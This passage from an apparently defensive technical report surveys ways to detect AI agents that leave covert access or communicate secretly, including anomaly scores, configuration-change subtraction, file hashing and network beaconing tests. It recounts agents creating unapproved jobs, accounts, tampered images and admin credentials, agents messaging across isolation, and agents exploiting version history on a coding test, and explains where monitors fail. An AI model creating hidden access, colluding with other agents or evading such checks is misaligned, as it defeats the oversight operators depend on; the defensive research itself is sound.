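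In *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025) arranged simulated employees' sessions in order, with 35 features for each session, and trained a transformer to reconstruct normal sequences. They then used an isolation forest to find outliers among the reconstruction errors. This method classified 96.6 per cent of users correctly, compared with 75.5 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder given unordered tables. But an ordinary autoencoder given the ordered data reached 96.9 per cent, so the gain came from the ordering, not the transformer. Malicious users made up 45 per cent of the test set, far more than in any real company.

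### What a language-model score measures

Some newer detectors write out each day of activity as text and use a language model to predict it piece by piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The anomaly score is the average surprisal, or negative log probability, of the $n$ tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Averaging dilutes rare events. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.5 and one has a probability of 0.01, the average is 0.73, compared with 0.69 if all 100 had a probability of 0.5. An agent can take hundreds of steps in a run, so one unexpected command could barely change the average. Scoring each step separately, or keeping only the highest values, avoids this.

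*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examined what such scores depend on. The main detector was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on simulated workdays of employees with no recorded misuse. The text for each day began with profile lines giving the date, job details and personality scores, followed by the day's activity. Angdembay compared each insider's days of misuse with the same person's normal days. The score over the whole text had an AUC of 0.68. Counting only the activity lines raised the AUC to 0.85 and improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. The profile lines alone had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance.

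The usual test for detectors hides this problem because it compares every misuse day with every normal day. In these data, 99.5 per cent of such pairs came from different people, so a detector can do well by telling people apart. That does not help an analyst who wants to know which of one person's days involved misuse.

Leaving the profile lines out of the score did not entirely remove their influence. When Angdembay replaced a worker's profile with someone else's and left the activity unchanged, the trained model predicted the activity less well, but the same model before training on the logs did not get worse. The score therefore depends partly on who the worker is. Agent logs contain similar material, such as standing instructions, role names and model versions, so a detector's designers should check how much it affects the score.

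An analyst will also want to know why an alert was raised. One approach is to find features in the model, which are patterns of neuron activity that occur more on days of misuse, and remove them to see how the predictions change. Angdembay removed five such features, and the model got worse at predicting activity, but no more so on misuse days than on matched normal days. The choice of features also depended on whom Angdembay compared the insiders with. In a second set of logs, the five selected features were active on only 14 of 73 misuse days, all belonging to two people.

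Even a well-chosen removal of features from a model needs a control, which is an edit that is as similar as possible but leaves those features in place. Researchers can reasonably measure similarity in more than one way. Angdembay calculated how far the similarity measure would have to change, in the least favourable direction, for the features' apparent effect to vanish. In 33 of 34 runs on seven models, a change of at most 18 per cent of the distance between two standard measures reversed the effect or removed at least 58 per cent of it. Random changes of the same size mostly left the effect intact, so an ordinary robustness check would not have revealed the weakness.

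Most of those runs used general-purpose models, and the effect in the trained detectors was often too small to measure, so the study does not show that every explanation of this kind is wrong. But it suggests that analysts should not treat a named feature as evidence about a person or an agent. The surprisal of individual lines is safer to show them because it points to entries they can check against the original log, although it does not reveal what the model relied on.

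### Combining weak signals

A first-seen event, a rare action and a high session score may each be too weak to justify an alert. One common way to combine them is the noisy-OR rule. Each signal has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and updates a running risk score $r$:

$$r \leftarrow 1-(1-r)(1-w)$$

Each signal of weight $w$ raises the score $r$ by a fraction $w$ of the gap between $r$ and 1. If signals with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 arrive close together, the score rises from 0 to 0.3, then 0.58, then 0.79.

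The score also decays over time, because otherwise every long-lived account's score would eventually approach 1. With a half-life of six hours, one-sixteenth of the score remains after a day. If the same three signals arrive a day apart, the score is 0.3 after the first, 0.41 after the second and 0.51 after the third, which is hardly more than the third signal would have produced alone. An agent that creates an account on Monday, adds a key on Tuesday and makes a test connection on Wednesday would therefore score much lower than one that did all three within an hour.

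The remedy is a second score that decays more slowly. With a half-life of 14 days, the three daily signals bring it to 0.77. Slower decay also lets harmless noise accumulate. If an account produces one harmless signal of 0.1 every day, its six-hour score levels off at about 0.11 and its 14-day score at about 0.70. The 14-day score therefore needs its own cut-off, and probably smaller weights for signals that recur often.

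Noisy-OR also treats signals as independent evidence. If one new account triggers a first-seen flag, a rarity score and a written rule, the formula counts the same event three times. A simple correction is to keep only the strongest signal from each event.

Longer memory can't make up for signals that are too weak. Ghantasala and colleagues added artificial attacks to the Los Alamos logs and measured how well their detector separated them from normal days. The AUC was 0.97 for bursts of failed logins, but only 0.70 for a few successful logins from an unfamiliar machine and 0.64 for two or three new destinations contacted slowly at night. The last two patterns are closer to what a hidden account or key would produce.

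Beadles and Cain used a simpler alternative to a running score, keeping only the highest-scoring windows from six consecutive days of activity. Using the top two windows gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the top three and about 0.13 for random guessing. In these data, misuse was concentrated in a few windows, and including more mainly added noise. However, a team looking for leftover access would need to search over weeks or months, not six days.

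### When the entity is an agent

Before building a baseline for an agent, defenders have to know which activity belongs to one. A process that both connects to a model service and starts command shells or automated browsers on the machine is better evidence of an agent than either sign alone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which concerns unapproved agents on employees' computers, argues that behaviour alone is not enough. The connection alone is not enough either, since a chat program makes the same one.

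An agent that runs only once has too little history for first-seen flags, so it can create a hidden account without raising one unless analysts track such agents by role or service account.

Shared credentials cause the opposite problem by mixing the work of many agents in one history. In the earlier example, an agent that made 50 connections scored 4.0 against its peers. If forty agents like those in the example share one account and vary independently, the spread of their total is about 6.3 times that of a single agent, and the same excess scores only 0.6. Hunt points out in *AEBA* that agents may also work with the inherited rights of the person they serve. Without a marker to separate the two, the agent's activity widens that person's baseline and makes misuse by either harder to detect.

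If an agent's activity is spread evenly over 24 hours, every hour has the same rarity of 3.2, so the timing of the agent's task is more useful than the hour of day. Unlike most employees' work, each run has a clear, recorded start and end. A login with that run's credential after the end deserves attention at any hour.

A new model version can change the behaviour of every agent in a company at once. The old baseline then produces many alerts, and updating it automatically may cause real misuse to be treated as normal along with the harmless changes. Developers can reduce the problem by recording the model version with each event and by running the new version on old tasks before release, so that analysts have a baseline on the first day.

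It is harder to set a baseline for an agent whose work varies. A coding agent may work in a new repository, install new packages and contact new addresses in every run, so first-seen events are routine and the normal range is wide. Comparing each run only with runs on similar tasks narrows the range but leaves fewer runs for the baseline.

Agents are easier to baseline than employees in one respect, because many copies may be doing similar work. *Hodoscope* (2026) uses this by comparing groups of runs and highlighting actions that are much more common in one group than in the others. It needs no prior examples of misbehaviour. The tool revealed that agents taking a coding test called Commit0 could recover the correct answers from the project's version history, which had inflated the scores of five models.

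A company can also create peers on purpose. It could give the build server task to 50 copies of the agent in isolated environments and see whether any of them creates a scheduled job. If none does, the job in the original run looks suspicious. But 50 runs can miss a harmless habit. One that appears in 6 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of being absent from all 50.

Copies of the same model share tendencies, so if most of them leave tokens behind, an agent that does so looks normal among its peers and gets a low anomaly score. Wijk and colleagues' account of one agent coordinating hundreds of others shows that misbehaviour can also spread through a peer group. Comparison with peers can identify an agent that behaves differently from the rest, but analysts need older runs, other models or a written rule to notice that the whole group is misbehaving.

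### Profiling tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a baseline from the tool calls of agents with narrow jobs. The system reads only the calls' inputs, outputs and order, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. It does not need the agent's instructions or reasoning.

TraceAegis first learns how an agent's tools depend on one another. It arranges them in levels, so that tools at one level lead to tools at the next, and tools on the same level can appear in any order. It uses these levels to cut each past run into short sequences. A language model then summarises the normal conditions for each sequence. For example, knee or arm pain may lead a hospital triage agent to refer a patient to orthopaedics.

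TraceAegis checks the structure of each new run and then its meaning. It flags a run that recommends a department before analysing the symptoms, because the steps are out of order. If the steps are in order but the run recommends the ear, nose and throat department for foot pain, it flags the mismatch.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a clinic agent and a procurement agent. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar sequence, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with inconsistent contents. The table compares how well three language models judged runs on their own and within TraceAegis. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in per cent.

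| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Procurement, model alone | Procurement, TraceAegis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94 / 78 | 97 / 96 | 95 / 76 | 93 / 93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98 / 78 | 93 / 97 | 96 / 49 | 94 / 93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59 / 76 | 72 / 93 | 98 / 35 | 77 / 71 |

TraceAegis mainly improved recall, sometimes with lower precision. Removing the learned structure hurt the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, the most. The score fell from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3. Removing the rules about meaning lowered it to about 0.9 with both models. In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that testers had planted in the work of a vulnerability-detection agent.

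The precision figures would not hold in ordinary use. The reported accuracy implies that the tests contained about as many abnormal runs as normal ones, and that in the best clinic result the detector wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of normal runs. If only 1 per cent of runs were abnormal, the same detector's precision would be roughly 23 per cent. The agents were also unusually easy to profile, because their normal runs averaged only about five tool calls at the clinic and nine in procurement. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) criticises TraceAegis for needing labelled templates for every scenario. It also cites another detector, trained on 35,000 artificial traces, that wrongly flagged two-thirds of harmless activity.

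TraceAegis would have particular trouble with the agent on the build server. A general-purpose agent does much of its work through a command shell, so a gateway may record the same tool name whether the agent runs a test or schedules a script. The order of tool calls then reveals little, and detection depends on reading the commands. The anomalies in the TraceAegis tests came from unsuitable requests and manipulated tool responses, so the tests did not measure whether it can catch an agent that leaves access in place on its own initiative.

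### The dispute over agent baselines

Security vendors say their existing methods also apply to agents. Chelmo (2026), in *What's New in New-Scale April 2026*, writes that the strengths of user and entity behaviour analytics "now apply to the agentic enterprise". Chelmo is a product marketing director at Exabeam, and the article announces new features for the company's own analytics product. The product builds baselines from signals such as an agent's request volumes, token usage, tool calls and outbound connections. Hunt, chief product officer at the competing vendor Securonix, describes an agent that summarises documents for one team and settles into a pattern of familiar files, users and tools. Both companies profit if customers accept the argument, and neither article reports a false-positive rate.

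Hunt's example is plausible because the agent's job is narrow, and the results for TraceAegis also suggest that baselines can work for agents with narrow jobs. Hunt concedes that unusual behavior may be "simply a legitimate change" in how people use the agent. If an agent's assignments change daily, much of what a baseline would flag could be legitimate change of this kind.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Signals in the Noise*, which draws on 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety. One AI safety researcher considered anomaly detection the best available approach to threats that nobody has seen before. But an engineer who had worked in security detection said of years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". In the engineer's experience, human-written signatures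 for known threats worked better. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection is the most practical method but has a mixed record.

Three of the specialists also assessed which behaviours could reveal an AI system acting on its own. None thought timing was a reliable sign, because an agent could copy human schedules or work at a similar pace. They preferred to look at output, especially work far more thorough than the task required, or great skill applied to a trivial goal. That advice is difficult to apply to a company's own coding agents, which often do more than they are asked during legitimate work.

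The interviews are a small sample of opinion and predate the Hugging Face incident, but the engineer's experience is still better evidence about anomaly detection in practice than a product announcement. It also fits the Los Alamos result, in which a one-line rule did slightly better than the full method. The vendors are probably right about agents that repeat a narrow job, but they have not shown that the method works for general-purpose agents. Detecting covert persistence may not require a complete model of an agent's normal behaviour, since an agent has a limited number of ways to leave access behind and defenders can write rules for many of them.

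## Detecting unauthorised configuration changes

Access that outlasts an agent's task usually depends on an object that remains afterwards, such as an account, a key, a scheduled job or an altered program. Defenders can look for that object without first deciding what normal behaviour is. If a hidden account goes unused for six weeks, an anomaly detector has no activity to score after the day the account was created, but the account appears in the system's list of accounts throughout. The search also works if the agent ran only once and has no history, or if every copy of the model misbehaves in the same way.

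The places to search are numerous but finite. In *Flight Data Recorder*, Verbowski, Kıcıman and colleagues (2006) cite a comparison of Windows settings before and after 120 malware installations, which found 34 types of setting that malware used to keep itself running. They then looked for every such setting, harmless or not, by recording which settings a program read before it loaded a file as code. They found 7,227 on 53 machines. During the monitoring, 44 per cent of these went unmodified, so administrators could have locked them. Only 19 per cent, or about 1,370, were both modified and shared by several programs, which makes them hard to lock and worth monitoring.

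### A subtraction

If $O$ is the set of objects that a scan observes, $D$ the objects in the organisation's declared configuration, and $A$ the objects that somebody has approved separately, then the objects left to explain are

$$U = O \setminus (D \cup A)$$

Suppose a scan finds seven scheduled jobs on the build server. The declared configuration lists five, and last week a manager approved a request for the sixth. The seventh, the agent's nightly job, is neither declared nor approved, so the analyst can flag it without knowing how often agents create jobs or whether this one is unusual.

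An altered backup script can keep the original's name, so a name alone is not enough to identify an object. If each entry combines a name, a machine and a fingerprint of the contents, the altered script counts as a new object and appears in $U$. The reverse subtraction, $D \setminus O$, lists objects that should exist but don't, such as a log collector that someone has removed.

Entries in $A$ need end dates so that a token approved for a single task appears in $U$ at the first scan after the task ends. The analyst still has to check whether the agent disclosed each object in $U$.

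### Snapshots of files

Tripwire, a free tool from 1992, applied this idea to files on Unix computers. Kim and Spafford (1993) explain in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* that they wrote it after repeated break-ins on the Internet, because administrators had trouble finding all the "backdoors" that intruders left. Tripwire computes a fingerprint, now usually called a hash, of each file on a list and stores the results in a database. For the best assurance, an administrator creates this database from a clean copy of the operating system on a machine with no network connection. Tripwire later repeats the calculation, often daily, and reports any files that someone has added, deleted or changed.

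Older checkers compared a file's length, owner and time of last modification, but an intruder with administrator rights could change the contents and leave all three as they were. A hash depends on the whole contents, but it must be long enough that two different files are unlikely to share one. Among 254,686 files at Purdue University and Sun Microsystems, different files often shared a 16-bit checksum but never a 128-bit hash.

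Most files change for good reasons, and Kim and Spafford worried that thousands of trivial entries would hide a dangerous one. Tripwire therefore lets the administrator choose which changes to report for each file. For example, it can ignore growth in a log file but report any change to the contents of a system program. Kim and Spafford preferred this to filtering a complete report afterwards, because a general filter could also remove interesting events.

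Anyone who can edit the database can make a new file look as if it had been there all along. Kim and Spafford recommended keeping the database on read-only media or on a separate, tightly controlled server. They also warned against automating its updates too much, since reviewing what goes into it is as important as reading the reports.

A daily snapshot misses a file that an agent creates and deletes between two scans. This is a smaller problem for covert persistence than for other misuse, because the file has to remain in place to be useful. A bigger problem is that a snapshot does not record who made a change.

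### Declared configurations and control-plane logs

Many organisations use text files to specify the accounts, networks and machines they want, and a program such as Terraform creates them. This practice, called infrastructure as code, gives defenders a ready-made $D$. Any difference between the files and the real system is configuration drift. *RIVA* (2026), which uses language-model agents to detect drift, attributes it partly to bugs that occur while a program creates the objects. Manual fixes, automatic scaling and emergency interventions cause more drift later.

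An ordinary drift check can miss a new account. Terraform normally compares only the objects it already manages, so it would detect a new permission on a managed account but not an account created outside Terraform. To find such accounts, defenders have to get a full list of accounts from the cloud provider and look for any that were not declared.

Unlike an inventory, control-plane logs typically record which credential made a change, when, and from what address, so an analyst can connect an unexplained account to a particular agent's run. But if a company deletes its logs after 90 days, an account that an agent created 100 days ago has no creation record, although it is still in the inventory. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began setting up a common baseline of monitoring for identities, networks and control-plane activity across its research environments.

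Another approach links the creation of an object to its later use. *Accurate and Scalable Detection and Investigation of Cyber Persistence Threats* (Liu, Shoaib and colleagues, 2024) traces the chain of events from a "persistence setup" to a "persistence execution" by a process with a remote connection. On well-known test data, the system's average false-positive rate was 93 per cent lower than that of earlier methods. The nightly job would provide both the setup and the execution if its script connected to an outside machine. An unused key provides only the setup, so a defender who waits for the execution will not learn about the key until somebody uses it.

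### Finding the owner and the request

Someone has to explain each object in $U$, which can be difficult long after the change. *The Secret Lives of Computers Exposed* (Verbowski, 2007) quotes an administrator at one organisation who emailed all the others to ask whoever kept changing a memory setting to stop, because it was taking down their site. The setting took effect only when a server restarted, which could be much later. Recordings later showed that a remote command, probably from a rogue administrative script, was changing it on tens of servers every two or three months.

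*LiveOps* (Verbowski, Lee and colleagues, 2006) describes a service that recorded changes on servers at Microsoft's MSN and could use the program, user and time of each change to match it to planned work. The matches were often inconclusive because work orders were too vague. An order might ask for a service pack without listing the files and settings that the service pack would change.

Loose matching is especially risky with agents. The agent on the build server created its nightly job under the same account and in the same few minutes as its authorised repair. A rule that compares only account and time would match both to the same request. A request for an agent's work should therefore list the lasting objects it allows, and the software should treat any others as unmatched.

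### From 5,000 changes to eight

In an invented example, a company with 200 servers records 5,000 changes a day to accounts, permissions, schedules, start-up settings and installed code. Software matches 98 per cent of them to the declared configuration or to an approved request. The remaining 100 would take one analyst almost 17 hours to review at ten minutes each.

Many of the 100 changes share a cause with others. One unregistered update replaced three files on each of 20 servers, making 60 changes. Three maintenance scripts each changed one setting on eight servers, making another 24. The last 16 changes form eight pairs, each on a single server, and one pair consists of the agent's schedule entry and the script it starts. Grouping related changes leaves the analyst with 12 items to review, which takes two hours.

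The analyst then orders the 12 by how rare they are across machines. The eight pairs come first and take 80 minutes. The update and the maintenance scripts each appear on at least eight servers with identical contents, so the analyst can ask the server team about them later. The analyst should not close an alert only because the same change appears on many servers, since an agent with access to the company's deployment system could put the same job on every server.

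The automatic match rate makes the most difference. At 95 per cent, the company would have 250 changes left over instead of 100, and at 99.5 per cent only 25. Matches can also be wrong. If one in 1,000 is, the 4,900 matched changes include about five unapproved ones a day, which grouping and rarity can't catch. The company can estimate this error rate by having someone check a random sample of matches.

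Grouping changes by program worked well on real servers. Verbowski and colleagues recorded 16.7 million changes on 34 MSN servers in a month, 97 per cent of them to content such as web pages and user data. The changes came from 12,509 program runs. Counting each program once a day reduced that number to 538, and counting it once for the whole month reduced it to 137. Prohibited software and settings accounted for 4,206 changes but only three programs. An analyst could examine 137 programs in a few days, though grouping by name alone would hide an altered copy of a familiar program.

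Rarity was a less dependable signal, because fewer than half of the configuration changes to the operating system, management tools and business software reached all 34 servers consistently. The servers belonged to five sites, so some differences were to be expected, but even the management software varied where the researchers had expected it to be the same. A change on only one server may just mean that an administrator did not finish applying it to the others.

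### Where false alarms come from

Updates are the most common source of these alarms. In the LiveOps data, 82 per cent of software installations on servers came from automatic update services or from programs updating themselves. Some servers had a new installation on 7 per cent of days and others on 80 per cent, mostly at unpredictable times. A company can prevent many of these alarms by adding the hashes of each official update to $A$ before the update arrives.

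Emergency work is harder to anticipate. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) draws on interviews with a major cloud provider, whose engineers sometimes bypassed the declared configuration to act quickly. This caused drift when nobody copied the changes back into the declared configuration. Engineers also added logging, tracing or temporary dashboards by hand. All of these changes were valid, but a detector can't distinguish them from unauthorised ones.

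Explicit bans on changes do not keep changes out of the records. MSN's administrators sometimes agreed to leave their servers alone for a period, which they called a lockdown. Verbowski and colleagues studied five sites and found that each had violations in at least one lockdown, and two had them in eight out of nine. Some violations were only diagnostic checks, but others were installations of service packs or new applications. Verbowski gives a slightly different count, with violations at two sites in all eight lockdowns.

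Uninstalled software also leaves files and settings behind. After the researchers uninstalled Microsoft Office, 1,490 settings remained in the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its configuration. The game Doom 3 left 418 settings and nine files. Nobody approved these leftovers individually or disclosed them, so they look like traces of covert persistence until an analyst checks whether they can grant access or start code.

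LiveOps compared the programs running on 126 production servers with an approved list and found that 37 servers (29 per cent) ran at least one unauthorised program in a month. Of the 18 unauthorised programs, seven were desktop applications or data-handling tools, three belonged to automatic updates, and neither administrators nor security experts could identify the other eight. Nobody established whether those eight were malicious, so the 29 per cent is not a false-positive rate. The result does suggest that a first scan of an ordinary company will find many unauthorised objects unrelated to an AI agent.

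Sorting changes by type can reduce the number of alerts to review. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents tfdrift, which uses more than 60 rules to sort cloud drift into four levels of risk. In more than 150 Terraform workspaces on Amazon's cloud, filtering by risk cut alerts by 73 per cent and kept 94 per cent of the changes relevant to security. The remaining alerts were therefore about 3.5 times as likely to be relevant as those in the unfiltered set. The filter also removed 6 per cent of the relevant changes, which is acceptable for general maintenance but less so if one of them is an agent's new key. Alerts about new accounts, keys and start-up code should probably bypass any such filter.

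The MSN figures are 20 years old, and companies that declare their whole configuration in code should now be able to match more changes automatically. The causes of false alarms have changed much less, judging by the 2025 interviews.

### Containers that disappear and services that stay

Developers often run each agent in a new container built from a fixed image. Little besides the agent changes the container during the run, so comparing the container's files with the image just before deletion shows nearly everything the agent added. Deleting the container then removes those additions.

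Anything an agent leaves behind can survive only outside the container, in a shared package store, a code repository, a cloud account, a memory store or the host machine. At OpenAI, responders examining the shared Artifactory service on 5 July found an unauthorised account, plugins that could run commands, and related configuration changes. Scanning only the containers could have missed all of these.

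Defenders can list a shared service's accounts, keys, plugins and settings before and after a group of runs, then compare the two lists. There are few good reasons to add an administrator to a package store during an AI evaluation, so this comparison should produce few false alarms. It also takes little effort, because the lists are short compared with a list of the files on a server.

The stored packages are harder to check because the collection changes whenever an agent requests a new package. Comparing each package's hash with the publisher's is safer than checking names. An OpenAI agent placed an altered container image in Artifactory's cache under the name of a trusted one, so a list of names would have looked correct. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the image.

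### The agent's own settings

An agent's behaviour depends on its configuration files, which defenders can monitor much as they monitor system programs. According to MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration*, these files define the agent's tools, credentials, instructions and behavioural settings. MITRE warns that adversaries may replace an agent's knowledge sources or turn off the controls that prevent harmful actions. An agent that can edit its own settings could do the same.

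| Object | Approved version | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Reviewed file under version control | Any difference in the hash |
| Tool settings | List of approved tools, addresses and permissions | A new tool, a new address or a wider permission |
| Tool descriptions | Copy saved at approval | A different description at the start of a run |
| Skills | Hash of the approved version | A new skill, or an update that nobody reviewed |
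| Memory | Record of which run wrote each entry | An entry with commands or credentials, or a rewritten old entry |
| Schedules and triggers | List of approved times and events | A run that no person or approved schedule started |

Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, lists malicious skills and poisoned skill updates as threats in its threat model, *Persistence (AML.TA0006)*. The risk of poisoned updates is a good reason to approve a specific version of a skill, because approving only its name also approves every later update.

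Outside tools cause a similar problem because their developers can change them without touching any file on the company's machines. MITRE notes that attackers can alter a tool's description or parameters, add hidden logic or redirect its output. Saving the description at the start of each run and comparing it with earlier copies would reveal changes to the description or parameters. Hidden logic on an outside server would not show up in a hash, so defenders would have to look for signs of it in the tool's results and network connections.

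Memory is supposed to change, so alerts for every new entry would soon be too numerous to be useful. Tripwire's treatment of log files suggests a compromise, which is to let the memory grow but report any deletion or rewriting of old entries. Software can then check new entries for commands, credentials and instructions to later agents. Long conversations need the same checks. Zenity, a security company that helped MITRE add agent techniques to its catalogue, points out that instructions in a chat thread can affect the rest of the thread, which may continue over several sessions.

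Official advice on agents is less specific. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced on 30 April that it had joined an Australian-led group of agencies in releasing *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. TechInformed reported that the guidance covers five areas of risk, including design and configuration. In its announcement, CISA recommended strong identity management, continuous monitoring and no broad or unrestricted access for agents. These measures make the subtraction easier because an agent with its own identity and narrow permissions can create fewer objects and leaves a clearer record of each one.

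### What the subtraction misses

The subtraction finds only objects that are missing from the approved list, so an agent that can change the list can evade detection. A coding agent may have permission to edit the files that declare a company's infrastructure. If it adds a nightly job there and the deployment system creates the job, $U$ is empty. The defence is to require approval from a person who did not request the change, and to stop agents from approving one another's work. The approver also has to read the change, which is difficult when agents submit hundreds a day.

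Automatic reconciliation can have the same effect by accident. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* proposes agents that take valid changes made outside the declared configuration and copy them into it. This saves engineers work, but if the agents mistake a hidden account for a valid change, the next scan will treat it as declared. Kim and Spafford's warning about automatically updating the Tripwire database largely applies here too.

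The inventory may also be too incomplete to filter out all legitimate items. Verbowski and colleagues compared the files and registry settings on 70 Windows machines with the lists that installers and the operating system kept. On servers, 37 per cent of files and 53 per cent of settings were on none of these lists, even after the researchers had excluded temporary and known user files. That is too many for any team to investigate. A more realistic plan is to watch only the objects that can grant access or start code, accept those already present, and investigate additions. This also accepts any persistence that predates the first scan, so the most important servers are worth rebuilding from a clean copy.

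Some malware runs only in memory and is never written to disk. Verbowski and colleagues put it outside the scope of Flight Data Recorder, and a file snapshot would miss it too. It normally disappears when the machine restarts, but a server may go months without a restart. A list of running programs can reveal some of it.

An agent may not need to leave anything behind if it can obtain valid credentials at any time. On 19 July, OpenAI agents recovered signing-key material that earlier activity had left in Artifactory's cache and used it to create new administrator credentials. OpenAI concluded that these agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant". A scan could have found the key material in the cache, but an agent that reads a key from its proper place and uses it later leaves no new object to find. Changing keys after each group of runs limits how long such access lasts.

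Decoys can also help. Tripwire's name comes from "trap files" that nobody has a reason to open, so a change in a file's last access time reveals a snooper. Defenders can plant credentials in the same way, and a login with one deserves investigation even if the agent has changed nothing on the system. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research environments.

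## Detecting hidden communication

A scan for unapproved objects can find a file that one agent leaves for another, but not a connection that leaves no object behind or a message encoded only in the timing of ordinary events. To detect these, defenders need records of who read and wrote shared data and how each workload used the network.

### Who writes and who reads

To look for a storage channel, an analyst can turn a shared store's access log into a graph of jobs and objects. Each write adds an arrow from the job to the object, and each read adds one from the object to the job. If job A writes a file and job B later reads it, the arrows lead from A to B, so A could have passed information to B. If B then writes another file that job C reads, information from A could have reached C as well.

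Suppose 1,000 isolated jobs share a package store, and each downloads 300 packages. The jobs should only read, and only packages that the store's administrators provided. The log normally contains 300,000 reads and no writes, and no job is connected to any other. Then job 17 writes a file, and jobs 212 and 640 read it. A detector that counts requests would barely register the change, since each of these three jobs made 301 requests instead of 300. In the graph, however, job 17 now has a path to two jobs that should be isolated from it, and the analyst can investigate without a statistical baseline. The write is informative even if no job reads the file, and so is an attempted write that the store refuses.

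The rule applies to OpenAI's package store, where Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Shared credentials hide these links between jobs. If all 1,000 jobs use one credential, the log shows a single account reading a file it wrote. Caching can create false links, because a job's first request for a package may add a copy to the store. The log has to distinguish copies the store fetched from files a job supplied.

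A path shows only that information could have passed, since job 212 may have ignored the file. Millen (1987) noted that methods for tracing information flow often flag leaks that do not exist. These false positives matter little when no paths should exist at all. But in a shared code repository, agents routinely read one another's work, so nearly every pair is connected, and the graph doesn't show whether a connection carried a hidden message or a useful comment.

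*Flowsh* (2026) presents a command shell that tracks how information flows within one agent's work and can block a transfer before it happens. The shell labels files and network addresses, records which of them each command touches, and checks the labels against a policy. For example, a policy could stop a command that has read login keys from contacting an unfamiliar website. Each command runs in a fresh sandbox, and its processes end when the command does, so commands can share information only through channels that the shell monitors. Because records of file access may arrive late, the shell pauses the sandbox and reads any outstanding records before checking a network request.

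### Call-backs, new destinations and volume

Network traffic is harder to judge because harmless software behaves much like malware. An infected machine often contacts the attacker's server at regular intervals, which security specialists call beaconing. If the nightly job's script contacts an outside machine, it does so once a day, but so does a program that checks for updates every night.

Haffey, Arlitt and Williamson (2018), in *Modeling, Analysis, and Characterization of Periodic Traffic on a Campus Edge Network*, used a simple test for regularity. They grouped connections between the same machines and measured the time gaps between connections. They counted a group as periodic if it had at least four connections and the variance of its gaps was below 0.5, or a standard deviation of about 0.7 seconds.

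Researchers found 244,569 periodic series among 15.2 billion connections in seven weeks of traffic at the University of Calgary. Peer-to-peer programs produced 48 per cent of the series, and other sources included clock synchronisation, backups and push notifications. The researchers also found a botnet, a network of infected computers, on the campus. Only 0.1 per cent of the series lasted essentially the whole seven weeks, because people turn off their computers and network addresses change.

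A limit in seconds suits short intervals better than long ones. The nightly job would need four nights to produce enough connections for the test. If its script did some work before connecting, and that work took between 5 and 30 seconds, the gaps between connections would have a standard deviation of about 10 seconds. The test would then miss the job, even though 10 seconds is only about 0.01 per cent of a day. Measuring the variation relative to the interval, which Haffey and colleagues also considered, avoids this problem.

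Flagging traffic only because it is regular still produces too many alerts. *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) covers two campuses whose users contacted more than 500,000 domain names a day. Over 15,000 of these showed periodic traffic. A model ranked them by their timing, history and connections to other machines, and sent about ten cases a day to analysts. Over ten months, the system found 1,387 malicious domains, including 781 that were new to the threat-information service VirusTotal. The number it missed is unknown because there was no complete list of malicious domains.

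Zhang and colleagues combined all traffic to each destination instead of examining each pair of machines separately. Combining the two campuses' data also revealed 43 per cent more periodic domains a day than analysing one network alone. Grouping traffic by destination should work well for detecting agents in short-lived containers. Each run may have a new address and make only one connection, but several runs that contact the same server can together produce a recognisable pattern.

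A connection's destination can be more informative than its timing. If a sandbox may contact only five addresses, a connection to a sixth needs explaining, just as a write to the package store does. For a coding agent with open internet access, a new destination on its own is weak evidence of hidden communication.

*Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* reports a test of a detection method on 20 simulated attacks, in which 98.33 per cent of its detections were correct and it missed 6.25 per cent of what it should have found. The attacks came from a challenge that gave participants hints, such as a machine already known to be compromised. Two months of real web logs from a large company were more difficult. An unexplained scheduled job could be a similar hint, because an analyst can examine every address its script contacts and look for other machines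 that contact the same addresses.

*Command & Control* (2014) recommends keeping separate baselines of traffic volume for each time window, device and network service, and checking for surges and unusually large transfers. This can reveal an agent copying a database, but it does little to detect one sending out a stolen 32-byte key, which is much smaller than an ordinary web page.

### Tunnels through permitted protocols

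A tunnel carries one kind of traffic inside another that the network allows. The domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, is a common carrier because most programs need it. In *Detecting DNS Tunneling*, Farnham (2013) notes that DNS often gets less security monitoring than web traffic and divides detection into payload analysis and traffic analysis.

Payload analysis examines individual requests for signs such as unusually long or random-looking names, while traffic analysis examines the requests together. If a build agent normally looks up 40 names in a run, a run with 4,000 different names under one domain deserves attention even if every name looks plausible.

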